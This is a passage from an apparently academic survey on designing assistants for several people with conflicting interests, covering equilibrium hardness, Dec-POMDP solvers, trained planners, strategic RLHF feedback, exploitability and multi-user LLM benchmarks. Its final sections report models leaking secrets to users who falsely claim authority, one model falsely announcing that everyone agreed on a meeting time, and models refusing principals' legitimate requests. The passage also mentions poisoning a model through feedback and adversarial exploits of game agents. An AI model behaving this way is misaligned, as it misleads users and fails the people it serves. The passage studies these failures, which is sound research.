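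*Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (Chen, Deng and Teng, 2007) shows that adding small random noise to a game does not make its Nash equilibria easy to find. There had been a natural hope that it would, partly because random games had turned out to be easy. An exact equilibrium of the noisy game is an approximate equilibrium of the original, with an error proportional to the noise. If the noise shrinks as an inverse power of *n*, the error does too, and finding equilibria that accurate is PPAD-hard. Chen, Deng and Teng still conjectured that noise of a fixed size would make the problem easy.

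Boodaghians and colleagues refuted that conjecture. They take a hard game and replace each action with a large block of copies. If Ana and Ben spread their play over many copies, the noise mostly averages out and the original payoffs remain. But they could settle on one or two copies where the noise happens to favour both. To prevent this, the proof adds a random zero-sum game, which forces every equilibrium to spread over many actions. Any equilibrium of the noisy game then yields an accurate equilibrium of the hard one. The problem stays PPAD-hard under randomised reductions, even if an algorithm has to succeed on only 1% of the noisy versions.

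Hard games can therefore remain hard after a slight change. But the theorem concerns very large games and accurate equilibria. In the published construction, a hard game with *b* actions becomes a noisy one with *b*¹⁰⁰, so even *b* = 2 gives about 10³⁰ actions. At a fixed error, the quasi-polynomial algorithm of Lipton, Markakis and Mehta works on noisy games as it does on all others.

Balcan and Braverman showed in 2017 that approximate equilibria are easier to find in games where small changes to the payoffs do not move the equilibria far. A designer should care most about these games, because if a slight error in estimating Ana's tastes would completely change the equilibrium, computing it exactly would not help predict what she will do.

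### Hard games made to order

Another way to show that hard instances are common is to write a program that generates them. The program must be fast, and every fast solver must fail on almost all the instances it generates. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018), a set of lectures by Tim Roughgarden, explains why theorists looked to cryptography for such programs. Assuming that P differs from NP is not enough, for much the same reason that finding a Nash equilibrium is unlikely to be NP-hard. Cryptography makes the stronger assumption that some problems are hard for randomly chosen keys.

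*TFNP in the Random Oracle Model* (Fleming, Göös and colleagues, 2026) reviews a decade of such results. The first, from 2015, produced hard PPAD problems from program obfuscation, which disguises how code works. Later ones used assumptions of the kind that support public-key encryption. The 2026 paper assumes only a random oracle, a perfectly random function that everyone can consult and nobody can predict. It proves that PPAD is then hard on average, meaning that a solver that consults the function polynomially many times has a negligible chance of finding a solution. A random oracle is an idealised version of the hash functions that protect passwords, and it is an open question whether a real hash function could take its place.

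If the cryptographic assumptions hold, the usual reductions turn these puzzles into ordinary payoff tables, so anybody could generate hard two-player games in bulk. But somebody has to build such games deliberately, and ordinary preferences, such as Ana's and Ben's tastes in food, don't contain these puzzles. The danger is more realistic if people can send the assistant long, structured descriptions of what they want, perhaps written by software, because somebody could hide a hard puzzle in one to stall the assistant. Short forms and a time limit would prevent most of this.

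### Solvers for matrix games

In 2004, Porter, Nudelman and Shoham tested equilibrium solvers on games from GAMUT, a program that generates games from families that economists and computer scientists have studied. Their own algorithm first looks for equilibria in which each player uses few actions, and discards actions that cannot be worth playing. On two-player games with 300 actions per player, from about twenty families, it was usually faster than Lemke–Howson, because most of the games had an equilibrium with very few actions. Games were harder to solve when the players' payoffs tended to move in opposite directions.

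Boodaghians and colleagues also note that Lemke–Howson runs much faster in practice than its exponential worst case. In Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025), Lance Fortnow likewise now treats an NP-completeness proof as a reason to try other approaches rather than give up.

The evidence from GAMUT is limited by the families of games it includes. Many are textbook games, which tend to have an equilibrium that a student can find, and none came from observing people who share an assistant.

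### Solvers for teams

The best-studied test problem for Dec-POMDPs is Dec-Tiger. Two agents face two doors, with a tiger behind one and treasure behind the other. At each step, each agent either opens a door or listens, which gives it a private, unreliable clue. The agents do best by opening the treasure door together, and they receive a large penalty for opening the wrong one. Whenever a door opens, the tiger and the treasure are assigned to the doors again.

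Each extra step roughly squares the number of policies. With four steps, each agent has about 14 million. Aras, Dutech and Charpillet (2018) solved this version exactly in 72 seconds in *Mixed Integer Linear Programming For Exact Finite-Horizon Planning In Decentralized Pomdps*, which first appeared in 2007. The only earlier method to solve it had needed hours. Other researchers reached five steps in 2009 and six in 2011. In 2023, Koops, Jansen and colleagues reached twelve in *Recursive Small-Step Multi-Agent A∗ for Dec-POMDPs*. With twelve steps, each agent has about 10^1,954 policies. On another problem, in which two robots collect cans and recharge their batteries, they raised the number of steps solved from 80 to 1,500.

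Their solver fixes one agent's action after one history at a time, and merges histories that leave an agent with the same beliefs. It decides which partial plans to drop by estimating what each could achieve if the agents could share their observations once. This estimate is never too low, so the solver never discards the best plan. *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray, 2026) still calls it the state of the art for exact solutions, and extends it to agents who can communicate some of the time. *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs* (2024) takes another exact approach, based on a proof that a planner can always, without loss, treat simultaneous moves as if the agents moved in turn.

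Approximate solvers go much further. Koops, Junges and Jansen (2024), in "Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A*", search for policies that use only an agent's last few observations, and limit how many partial plans the search explores. They separately compute an upper bound on the best possible reward by assuming that the agents occasionally see the true state. The difference between this bound and a policy's reward is the most that the policy could be improved. The table combines their upper bounds with the best policies that they or others have found.

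| Test problem | Steps | Best policy found | Upper bound | Largest possible shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box Pushing: two agents push small boxes alone or a large one together | 100 | 2,433.5 | 2,453.4 | 0.8% |
| Mars Rovers: rovers visit sites and collect data | 100 | 253.9 | 265.7 | 4.4% |
| Grid: two robots try to meet | 50 | 40.5 | 47.2 | 14% |
| Dec-Tiger | 100 | 170.9 | 206.4 | 17% |

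The search took little computing time. On Box Pushing with 100 steps, the fast settings found a policy with a value of 2,431.4 in nine seconds total, and the slower settings took 401 seconds to raise that value by two points. On Grid, the best long-term policies require accepting lower rewards early on, and the search tends to miss them.

The percentages depend on the baseline. In Dec-Tiger, agents who act at random for 100 steps lose about 4,622 points. With that score as the baseline, the best known policy is within 1% of the upper bound. The NEXP-hardness of approximation concerns much smaller errors, so it is consistent with this result.

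*Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2026) presents an algorithm for finding a joint policy that no agent can improve alone, rather than the best joint policy. It runs in polynomial time and gives each agent a small, fixed number of memory states. Improving one agent at a time is the obvious way to find such a policy, but it can settle on a poor one. Suppose two agents score 2 if both choose A, 6 if both choose B, and −10 if they differ. If each starts by choosing A 90% of the time, the other's best reply is A, and they settle for 2. The algorithm avoids this by first exaggerating the weight of high rewards, so that the chance of a 6 outweighs the risk of a −10, and then gradually removing the exaggeration. It also changes the policies in small steps.

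With 100 steps and two memory states per agent, the method came within about 4% of the best known reward on Box Pushing. On Dec-Tiger, also with 100 steps, it reached 120 with two memory states, about 30% below the best known reward, and 152 with four. Even agents with no memory, which use only their latest observation and the time, scored 252.6 on Mars Rovers, one of the two largest problems in the collection. This was more than either of the earlier solvers in the comparison scored. Sinha and colleagues conclude that the largest benchmarks are easier than their size suggests, and that researchers need problems in which memory matters.

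Ana has far fewer possible policies for her week with the shared car than an agent has in twelve steps of Dec-Tiger, but neither count measures how much of the past an agent has to remember in order to act well.

Sokota, Lockhart and colleagues combined the coordinator method with neural networks in *Solving Common-Payoff Games with Approximate Policy Iteration* (2021). Their method usually found the best joint policy in two games with up to tens of thousands of states and hundreds of actions, while earlier methods of this kind had mostly stopped at hundreds of states and fewer than ten actions. *Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (2025) covers problems in which actions have no random effects but agents may have thousands of possible observations. The number of joint histories still grows exponentially because the starting state is uncertain, so the method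 looks for policies that no agent can improve alone.

The problems in the table have two agents each. Karabulut and Braun (2026), in *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs*, show how to handle many agents if they fall into a few groups of interchangeable members. One then only has to count how many members of each group follow each policy. Twelve interchangeable agents with eight policies each have about 69 billion joint policies but only 50,388 different counts. Forty colleagues who differ only in whether they prefer mornings or afternoons would form two such groups, but if all forty had different preferences, each would be a group of one.

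### What nobody has measured

There appears to be no standard collection of multi-principal assistance games. In the Dec-POMDP benchmarks everybody wants the same thing, and GAMUT's matrix games have no assistant. Research on solvers for POSGs, where players' rewards can differ, has concentrated on easier cases. Karabulut and Braun list work on games with exactly opposed rewards, games where only one player is uncertain, and games with a shared reward. A dynamic programming method from 2004 applies to the general case, but it only removes policies that are never better than the alternatives and does not choose among the equilibria that remain.

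The nearest substitutes are the cooking game for one person, the gridworlds in which one demonstrator misleads an assistant, and the ridesharing games with a mediator. Each was designed to illustrate a particular method, so we can't tell from them how often a household or an office would produce a hard instance.

A useful collection would record real requests for shared things, such as cars, rooms and evenings, along with what people privately wanted and how they behaved once they knew the assistant's rule. Their behavior is the most difficult part to record because it changes whenever the rule does. Without such data, claims that real instances are easy or hard rest on analogy with other problems.

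### The same debate about elections

Voting theorists have argued for more than thirty years about whether typical instances are hard, but in their field hardness is desirable. Gibbard's theorem implies that under nearly every voting rule, a voter can sometimes gain by lying. In 1989, Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick suggested that computational hardness could protect elections, because a voter might be unable to work out which lie to tell. They described a rule under which finding the winner is easy but deciding whether one voter can make a chosen candidate win is NP-complete. Bartholdi and Orlin proved the same in 1991 for the single transferable vote, which eliminates the weakest candidate in each round and passes those votes to the voters' next choices.

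The protection depends on having many candidates. A voter can rank three dishes in six ways and five dishes in 120, so Ana could try them all. Ten candidates can be ranked in about 3.6 million ways, which a computer can still check. An assistant that learns by feature matching lacks this protection, because the misleading demonstration is easy to compute even in the worst case.

Researchers later studied how often it is hard to find a successful lie when there are many candidates. Conitzer and Sandholm argued in 2006 that no reasonable rule is usually hard to manipulate, given certain assumptions about how votes are distributed. In 2008, Friedgut, Kalai and Nisan studied three-candidate elections in which voters' rankings are random. They proved that under any rule that treats candidates alike and is far from a dictatorship, a random voter who submits a random false ranking gains with a probability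 that shrinks only polynomially as the number of voters grows. Other researchers extended this to more candidates. A voter with a computer can therefore try random lies until one works, without solving the NP-complete problem. In experiments with the single transferable vote, Toby Walsh found in 2010 that a computer could almost always find a successful lie quickly or prove that none existed.

People who see computational hardness as a protection against manipulation can object that real voters' rankings are not random, and that a polynomially small chance of successful manipulation may still be tiny in a large electorate. A single voter also rarely affects the result, and hardness adds little protection against groups. For many common rules, Xia and Conitzer showed in 2008 that a group much smaller than the square root of the number of voters can hardly ever change the outcome, while a much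 larger group nearly always can. With 10,000 voters, a group's power to change the outcome is uncertain only when it has around 100 members. Hard cases may exist in that range, but they would matter in few elections.

The same reasoning makes worst-case hardness less of an obstacle to design. Even if the hardest inputs are intractable, a voter can still find a lie that helps them in an ordinary election, and an assistant can still find a good plan for an ordinary week. But the designer needs stronger evidence about typical instances than the manipulator does, because a manipulator who succeeds once in 100 attempts has overcome the protection that hardness was supposed to provide, while an assistant that finds a good plan once in 100 attempts is useless.

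The assistant can often tell when it has failed. It can quickly check a proposed equilibrium of a matrix game, and for a team problem it can compare its plan with an upper bound, as Koops and colleagues do. If the result is poor, it can switch to a simple rule, such as drawing two dishes at random and letting the housemates vote. But people will learn when the assistant switches, and a housemate who prefers the simple rule may start sending reports that make the solver fail. The designer therefore has to judge the solver and the fallback as a single mechanism.

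## Experiments with trained policies

A designer can also train an assistant by trial and error instead of using a solver. Training doesn't require computing an equilibrium, so the hardness theorems matter here only if trained assistants perform badly or people can exploit them.

### A building assistant for one person

The experiment closest to a large assistance game has only one principal. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help a person build a house in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft. Only the person sees the blueprint. The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each holding one of ten block types, including air. Both players gain a point for each correct placement or removal of a block and lose one for each mistake. There are about 10^400 possible houses, whereas earlier experiments with assistance games had fewer than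 20 possible goals.

Laidlaw and colleagues fixed a model of how the person behaves, so the assistant faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) whose hidden state includes the blueprint. They first trained the assistant with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that makes actions more likely when higher rewards follow them. Working alone, the simulated person completed 71% of the house with 200 placements and removals. With the PPO assistant, the person needed 203, and the assistant's net contribution was zero. Changes to the network and the rewards raised that contribution to only 7% of the house.

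The scoring helps explain this. If a block is right with probability *p*, placing it earns 2*p* − 1 points on average, which is negative when *p* is below one half. Most of an untrained assistant's placements are wrong, so during PPO training it learns to place almost nothing, before it has learned to guess the blueprint.

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, and separates prediction from choosing actions. From the history of the game, a neural network outputs four things: promising actions for the assistant, the expected total reward, the likely block type in each cell of the blueprint, and the person's likely next action. Before each move, the assistant simulates many continuations. In each one, it tries an action, samples the person's action from its prediction, and estimates the reward from its predicted blueprint. Training adjusts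 the network to match the actions the search favoured, the rewards that followed, the true blueprint, and the person's actual actions.

With this assistant, the simulated person needed only 158 placements and removals, and the pair completed 80% of the house. The assistant built 27% of it. Switching off the search after training made no difference, so the network had learned what the search found.

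The problem is easier than the number of goals makes it sound, because each cell scores separately. The assistant can estimate its reward from 11,000 probabilities, ten for each of 1,100 cells, without needing one for each house. The experiment is therefore also evidence that structure helps. Goals whose parts depend on one another, such as a menu in which the wine is good only with the fish, would be harder to divide this way.

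### Choosing a model of the person

An assistant trained with a simulated person is useful only if real people behave like the simulation. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models, using 18 recorded games played by five people. Two models learned to build houses by maximising reward. Three imitated the recordings. The other three used piKL, a method that searches for rewarding actions but favours those that are likely under the imitation model. The table shows the two reward-maximising models and the versions of the other models trained on all the recordings. A lower prediction error means that the model gave a higher probability to what people did.

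| Model of the person | Prediction error for people building alone | Share of the house built alone in ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward maximiser trained with PPO | 12.23 | 99% |
| Reward maximiser trained with AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation with search (piKL) | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The reward maximisers were much too efficient and predicted people badly. Pure imitation predicted individual actions best, but its small errors accumulated and it built too slowly. The piKL models came close to people on both measures. When each assistant worked with all eight simulated people, those trained with piKL models generally did best, and those trained with reward maximisers did worst.

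A wrong model can also leave people unable to correct the assistant. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove this for assistants that expect people to act as if they were alone. Their example uses building blocks, but the same problem can arise in the kitchen. Suppose soup has to start with tomatoes, while a sandwich can start equally well with tomatoes or bread. The assistant thinks there is a 25% chance that Ana wants soup. If she takes out tomatoes, its estimate rises only to 40%, because it expects half of the people who want sandwiches to do the same, so it makes a sandwich. If she takes out bread, it also makes a sandwich, so she cannot get soup either way. An assistant that expected her to choose informative actions would take tomatoes to mean soup, because she would have taken out bread if she wanted a sandwich.

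Laidlaw and colleagues then tested their assistant with 16 people. After a practice round, each person built the same house four more times, in random order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant that imitated an expert helper, and with a human expert. People needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for the human expert. They particularly liked that when they broke one or two misplaced blocks, AssistanceZero removed the others.

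One person who wants help has little need for a proof that this assistant is close to optimal, because the useful comparison is between building with it and building alone.

### Adding a second builder

Suppose Ana and Ben want different houses on the same plot, and the assistant maximises their total score. If the designer fixes a model of both people's behaviour, the assistant's problem is still a POMDP, but with two hidden blueprints. The assistant should place a block when the probability that Ana wants it and the probability that Ben wants it add up to more than one. The training method would not need to find an equilibrium, however strongly Ana and Ben disagreed.

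If the assistant treats a broken block as a correction, a habit that people liked in the study, users who get to know it could manipulate it. Ana could break one block of Ben's wall to make the assistant demolish the rest. Recordings of people who build alone or with a helper contain no such manipulation, so a model trained on them would not predict it.

Garrido-Merchán states that treating other players as part of the environment is correct only while their behaviour stays fixed, so it is incorrect when they are learning too. A single principal may also change their behaviour, but only principals who disagree with each other have a reason to mislead the assistant.

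### Poker and Diplomacy

Games with several self-interested players provide older evidence that training can work without an exact equilibrium. In 2019, Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm's program Pluribus beat leading professionals at six-player poker. It learned through self-play, in which copies of a program play one another. This kind of self-play approaches a Nash equilibrium in two-player games with exactly opposed interests, but it isn't guaranteed to do so with six players.

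Poker gives players little opportunity to cooperate, but Diplomacy requires it. In this board game, seven players fight over 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. Everyone moves at once, and an attack often succeeds only if another player's unit supports exactly the right move. Researchers first studied a version in which players cannot talk. A player often has more than 10^20 possible actions in a turn.

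Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA entirely through self-play. It approximates an equilibrium at each turn among a small set of candidate actions, which a neural network proposes and a search improves. In a two-player version of the game, DORA scored 78% against top human players, after a correction for luck. In the full seven-player game, equally good players would average 14.3%. One DORA playing against six copies of SearchBot, an agent that had learned from human games, averaged 11.0%. One SearchBot playing against six DORAs averaged 1.1%. Two DORAs from separate training runs also did badly against each other. One scored 7.5% against six copies of the other, which scored 3.2% in the reverse match.

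Each training run had apparently reached a different equilibrium, with its own habits about whom to support and where to attack. Households differ in the same way. In some, whoever finishes the milk buys more, and in others, whoever gets home last buys it. Both habits are equilibria, because nobody gains by buying a second bottle or by leaving the household without any. An assistant that sent reminders based on the wrong habit would produce two bottles or none. Even with an instant and exact equilibrium solver, the designer would still have to find out from Ana and Ben which habit they have.

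### Anchoring self-play to human habits

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, kept self-play close to human habits throughout training. Their agent, Diplodocus, extends piKL, the method behind the best human models in the Minecraft experiment. Each player in the simulation maximises

expected reward − λ × *D*(π, τ)

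where π is the player's policy, τ is a model that imitates human players, and *D* measures how far π departs from τ. The result is to choose each action *a* with a probability proportional to τ(*a*) · exp(*Q*(*a*)/λ), where *Q*(*a*) is its average reward. Suppose that people choose a certain move 10% of the time and its only alternative 90% of the time, and that the rarer move is worth 0.1 more. With λ = 0.1, the player chooses it 23% of the time. With λ = 0.01, the player chooses it almost always.

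Diplodocus plans as if the other players have a mixture of λ values, so that some follow habit and others calculate more, but it plays with a low λ itself. It therefore predicts human behaviour without copying human mistakes.

The researchers tested four agents in 200 games with 62 people. Each game had one agent and six people, who did not know which player was the agent.

| Agent | How it learned | Average score against people |
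|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a strong anchor to human play | 27% |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with a weaker anchor | 26% |
| BRBot | Finding the best reply to a model that imitates people | 23% |
| DORA | Self-play alone | 13% |

Each score has a standard error of three or four points, so the tournament does not clearly separate Diplodocus from BRBot or from the best human players. It does show that DORA was much weaker when playing with humans. Starting from a human-like policy and then training with unrestricted self-play did not solve this problem, because the agent drifted away from human habits as training continued. Later in 2022, Meta's Cicero added conversation to Diplodocus's approach. In 40 online games of full Diplomacy, it scored more than twice the average of its human opponents.

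BRBot's result is the most relevant to a designer who wants to avoid computing equilibria. BRBot only had to learn a good reply to predicted behaviour, which is a single-agent problem, and it came within a few points of the best agents. An equilibrium is a prediction of how people will behave, so if a designer has a better prediction from data, the assistant can use that instead. Diplodocus does compute approximate equilibria, but only within a model that keeps the players close to human habits.

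### Planners for groups of people

The experiments closest to an assistant for several people with conflicting interests use a trained planner to divide money or arrange contacts. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) studied groups of four who depend on a shared pool of 200 units in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource*. In each round, the planner gives each player some of the pool. Players keep what they like and return the rest. The returned amount grows by 40%, but the pool can never exceed 200 units.

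If everyone returns about 71% of what they get, the pool stays the same size, but each player would rather leave this to the others. When the planner always divides the whole pool equally, returning a unit adds 1.4 to the pool, but the player who returned it gets back only 0.35 in the next round. If the planner instead gives in proportion to what each player last returned, a player who returns nothing in one round never receives anything again.

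Koster and colleagues recorded several hundred groups playing under simple rules of this kind and trained neural networks to imitate the players. They then used the imitations to train a planner to maximise the total that players kept, and tested it on new people. The planner generated about 150% more than the best simple rule, and players' earnings were more equal than under the proportional rule. When players returned nothing, the planner cut them off, usually for one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer to bring them back. It also divided the pool more equally when the pool was fuller.

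The researchers then wrote a simple rule that imitates the planner. It divides a fraction (*R*/200)^22 of the pool equally, where *R* is the pool's current size, and the rest in proportion to what players last returned. When the pool is 90% full, only about a tenth of it is divided equally. In a test where players read a description of the rule beforehand, it did about as well as the trained planner. A retrained planner later earned slightly more, but players found the simple rule fairer and easier to understand, and preferred to play under it.

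These planners never calculate an equilibrium of the game among the players, but they can influence which one the group reaches. *Deep mechanism design* points out that such games often have equilibria in which people preserve a shared resource and others in which they exhaust it, and suggests that a planner could steer people towards the better ones. In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* (McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues, 2023), a trained planner recommended which members of a group should interact. By the end, the members cooperated 77.7% of the time, compared with 42.8% in groups whose connections stayed fixed. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) studies the case where people draw on several overlapping pools.

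The planners are given that everyone wants money, and they observe what everyone returns. An assistant in an MPAG must also infer what each person privately wants. No published experiment appears to have trained one assistant to serve several real people by inferring their conflicting preferences from their behaviour.

### Strategic feedback during training

People can also influence a shared assistant while it is still learning. Many language models learn through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of outputs, and the developer fits a reward function to their choices, then trains the model to produce outputs that earn high reward. If several people's comparisons shape one reward function, each person has a reason to exaggerate their preferences.

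Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a single strategic person can make the policy almost arbitrarily bad when it is trained with a method designed to maximise the welfare of people with different preferences. In their example, one person disagrees with everyone else and gains influence by pretending to care a great deal about a feature that nobody values.

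They also use Gibbard's theorem to show that any method that removes the incentive to lie achieves at most 1/*k* of the best welfare in the worst case, where *k* is the number of people. That worst case requires many options. With three dishes and 100 people, for example, picking a dish at random gives nobody a reason to lie, and it achieves at least a third of the best welfare if no reward is negative.

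Their own method estimates how much each person values each feature and takes the median, much as an assistant might choose the middle of three preferred temperatures. It allows for uncertainty in the estimates by choosing the policy that does best under the least favourable plausible medians. The incentive to lie shrinks as people make more comparisons, roughly halving each time the number of comparisons quadruples. This result holds only if the assistant can adjust each feature independently of the others. The welfare guarantee requires many people, because part of the possible shortfall shrinks only as their number grows. The guarantee could therefore be useful for a company with thousands of reviewers, but it is weak for two housemates.

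*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) finds less room for manipulation when people are decisive. If each person always picks the same option in a given comparison, RLHF approaches a rule that takes a separate vote on each issue, and nobody gains by lying under that rule. If choices vary by chance, people can also misstate how strongly they prefer something, though this matters less the more decisive they are. But decisive answers hide how much a person cares.

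Checking people's answers against the facts can also keep them honest. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) considers drivers whose traffic reports help train a navigation app's language model. Drivers may exaggerate to gain influence, so the app later compares their reports with road sensor data and gives more weight to drivers who were accurate. Hao and Duan prove that this makes honesty worthwhile, and that the total shortfall compared with relying on the best driver grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. Under standard methods, including the median, the shortfall can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. But no sensor can check whether Ana prefers curry, so this method works for disputes about facts but not tastes.

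*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found that one ordinary user's feedback could lastingly change a language model's behaviour for all its users.

### Measuring exploitability

A high average reward does not show that a policy is safe from manipulation. The rule that adds up the rewards Ana and Ben report for each dish would get a perfect score in tests with honest housemates, even though Ana and Ben can each gain by exaggerating.

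A policy's exploitability is how much the best-responding opponent or user could gain against it. Researchers estimate it by freezing the policy and training an opponent to beat it. This is much easier than finding an equilibrium, because the frozen policy is part of the opponent's environment. The difficulty of computing equilibria therefore doesn't protect an assistant from being exploited.

DORA shows that a strong policy can be far from safe. Top players could practise against it as often as they liked in the two-player game, and they still lost. Bakhtin and colleagues' 2021 paper also reports the results of training opponents specifically to beat it.

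| How they trained the opponent | Opponent's win rate against DORA |
|---|---|
| DORA's own training method, adapted to exploit it, but without learning to propose new actions | 65.7% |
| A standard reinforcement learning method | 77.0% |
| DORA's own training method, fully adapted to exploit it | 90.5% |

Letting DORA search for additional actions during play reduced the highest figure only to 85.8%.

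In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues similarly trained a Go-playing opponent that beat KataGo, a program far stronger than any human, in more than 97% of games. Amateurs could easily beat this opponent, because it had only learned to lead KataGo into one kind of blunder. A human player then learned the trick and beat KataGo without a computer's help. KataGo's developers and the researchers tried several defences, but newly trained opponents got around them.

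Each of these win rates is a lower bound on what the best opponent could achieve. If the researchers had tried only the weakest method against DORA, they might have thought it fairly robust. When a search finds no exploit, a different method or a larger budget might still find one, whereas a proof that honesty is each person's best strategy covers every lie, including those nobody has thought of.

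Designers can sometimes bound exploitability from above without such a proof. They can fix the assistant's policy and everyone else's behaviour, then calculate how much Ana could gain if she saw the whole state, including the assistant's memory. With that information, she faces an ordinary MDP. Her true gain cannot be larger than the calculated one, because extra information never makes her best strategy worse. The calculation is practical for a rule with a small memory, such as one that tracks who had the car last, but not for a large neural network whose memory can take too many values to enumerate.

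For a shared assistant, the test should also record who loses, because Ben loses when Ana manipulates a household assistant, whereas DORA itself loses when an opponent beats it. A designer can train a simulated version of each principal to maximise that person's own reward, then measure how much it gains and how much the others lose. Pairs who collude need a separate test, because even an exact Nash equilibrium only rules out gains by one person acting alone.

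### When people adapt

Real people may not behave like trained opponents. In a final experiment by Koster and colleagues, groups played three games in a row with either the retrained planner or the proportional rule. Players' total earnings rose from the first game to the third with the planner and fell with the proportional rule. Familiarity with the planner helped, even though each player could still gain by free-riding. But the games averaged fewer than 30 rounds, the players were strangers, and the stakes were small.

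If people's habits change, the designer can record the new behaviour and train again, as Koster and colleagues did. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues proved a learning guarantee for one person that depends partly on how often the person's policy changes and how well the assistant keeps up. With several principals, frequent retraining gives people another reason to distort their behaviour if they know it will be used to train the next assistant.

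Exploitability matters most when people have a lot to gain and plenty of time to experiment, as with an assistant that divides a department's budget every quarter or one that schedules custody for separated parents. The danger is greater if people can run their own copy of the assistant, because they could then use software to try millions of requests. A household that requests the car five times a week makes only 260 requests a year, which is few for trial and error. But if the same assistant serves a million households, one person can discover a trick and publish it, as happened with KataGo.

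Worst-case complexity matters much less if people mostly want the same thing, or if the decision is small and others would notice a lie. For example, a housemate who pretends to hate pizza has to keep pretending at every meal. In such cases, a trained assistant that does well with real people is probably good enough, even if nobody knows how far its policy is from an equilibrium.

Where the stakes are higher, a designer can limit the damage with a fixed rule and let the trained policy decide the rest. For example, Ana and Ben could each have the car on two fixed evenings a week, and the assistant would assign only the fifth. Ana could then gain at most that one evening by exploiting what she learns about the policy.

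## Tests of language-model assistants with several users

Companies already offer language-model assistants that take instructions from a team, and researchers have begun to test them with several users at once. The results are evidence about whether today's shared assistants fail in the ways one would expect from the hardness proofs.

The proofs concern how the work of solving a game grows with its size, so nothing follows from them about three people choosing among five options. If this growth were the main obstacle for assistants, they would do well on small problems and much worse as the number of people, options or steps increased. They would also keep failing after being told everything relevant, including who wanted what, because the tiling games are hard even for a planner with a complete description of the game.

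### Simulated colleagues

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) present the broadest test, Muses-Bench, in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*. They gave 26 models three kinds of office work.

In one task, the assistant must follow instructions from several employees at once. For example, a chief executive might want all work on a new product halted while an engineer asks to continue it. Each user has an authority level, and the prompt states that the user with the higher level takes priority in any conflict. Yang and colleagues score whether the assistant selects the right requests and, separately, how many checkable requirements its answer meets, such as a limit of 100 words. GPT-5.6-Sol met 94.2% of the requirements when requests were compatible and 86.8% when they conflicted.

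In another task, the assistant guards restricted information, such as a salary database, and has a list of who may see it. Other users try to get the information, sometimes by falsely claiming authority or pleading urgency. The privacy score is the percentage of unauthorised users who learn nothing secret, and the utility score is the percentage of authorised users who get what they asked for. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. GPT-5.6-Sol leaked almost nothing, but its utility score was only 60.4.

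The hardest task was scheduling a meeting. In half of the 216 scenarios, participants stated their availability at the start. In the other half, they revealed some constraints only if the assistant asked. The assistant succeeded if the final time suited everyone who had to attend. The best model, GLM-5.3, succeeded 80.1% of the time. As groups grew from two people to twenty, success rates fell and conversations got longer.

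Finding a meeting time is computationally easy, even though the effect of group size resembles what a hardness theorem would predict. With 20 people and 40 possible times, a program needs at most 800 checks. In one failed conversation among six participants, Rupert could meet on Wednesday only at 11:00 or 14:00, and Oliver offered 11:00 or 13:00. Llama-3-70B announced that everyone had agreed on 10:30, when it only needed to ask the other four about 11:00.

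Yang and colleagues also ran the same scenarios with a single organiser who answered from everybody's calendars. Success rose by 15 to 32 percentage points in the four models they tried. GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 63.0% to 94.4% when participants disclosed everything at the start. The constraints were the same, so the lower success rates came from dealing with separate speakers. Some of the difficulty may have come from the language model that played the speakers, since success fell by 3 to 28 percentage points when they used a weaker model for this role.

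In all three tasks, Yang and colleagues fix the priorities in advance: authority levels for instructions, a list of names for access, and equal weights for required participants in meetings. They therefore test whether an assistant obeys these rules, and leave the choice of rules to later work. Some simulated users lie about their authority, but the benchmark does not test what happens when users invent appointments to get a more convenient meeting time.

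### Who is speaking, and what they may know

Developers train most language models on conversations with one user. The interfaces in Muses-Bench had no separate roles for different users, so Yang and colleagues put everyone's messages, labeled by name, into a single user turn. In one variant, they gave the most junior employee the highest authority and told the models to ignore job titles. The share of requirements that Claude Sonnet 4.5 met was 6.7 percentage points lower than when titles matched authority, while three other models did about equally well either way.

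In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi (2026) study a different setting, where the assistant represents one person, its principal, in talks with someone else. Suppose Ana wants to sell her car for $15,000 and tells the assistant in confidence that she would accept $12,000. The assistant fails her if it tells a buyer her minimum, gives in when the buyer threatens to leave, or hints that she is in a hurry. It also fails her if it refuses to summarise her own notes for her. Their benchmark, PrincipalBench, contains 75 such cases, with language models playing the other party.

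Of the 13 models tested, nine failed the principal in less than 20% of runs, one in 46%, and three in 54% to 75%. On the main set of cases, the worst three refused a legitimate request in 67% of runs and leaked secrets in 3%.

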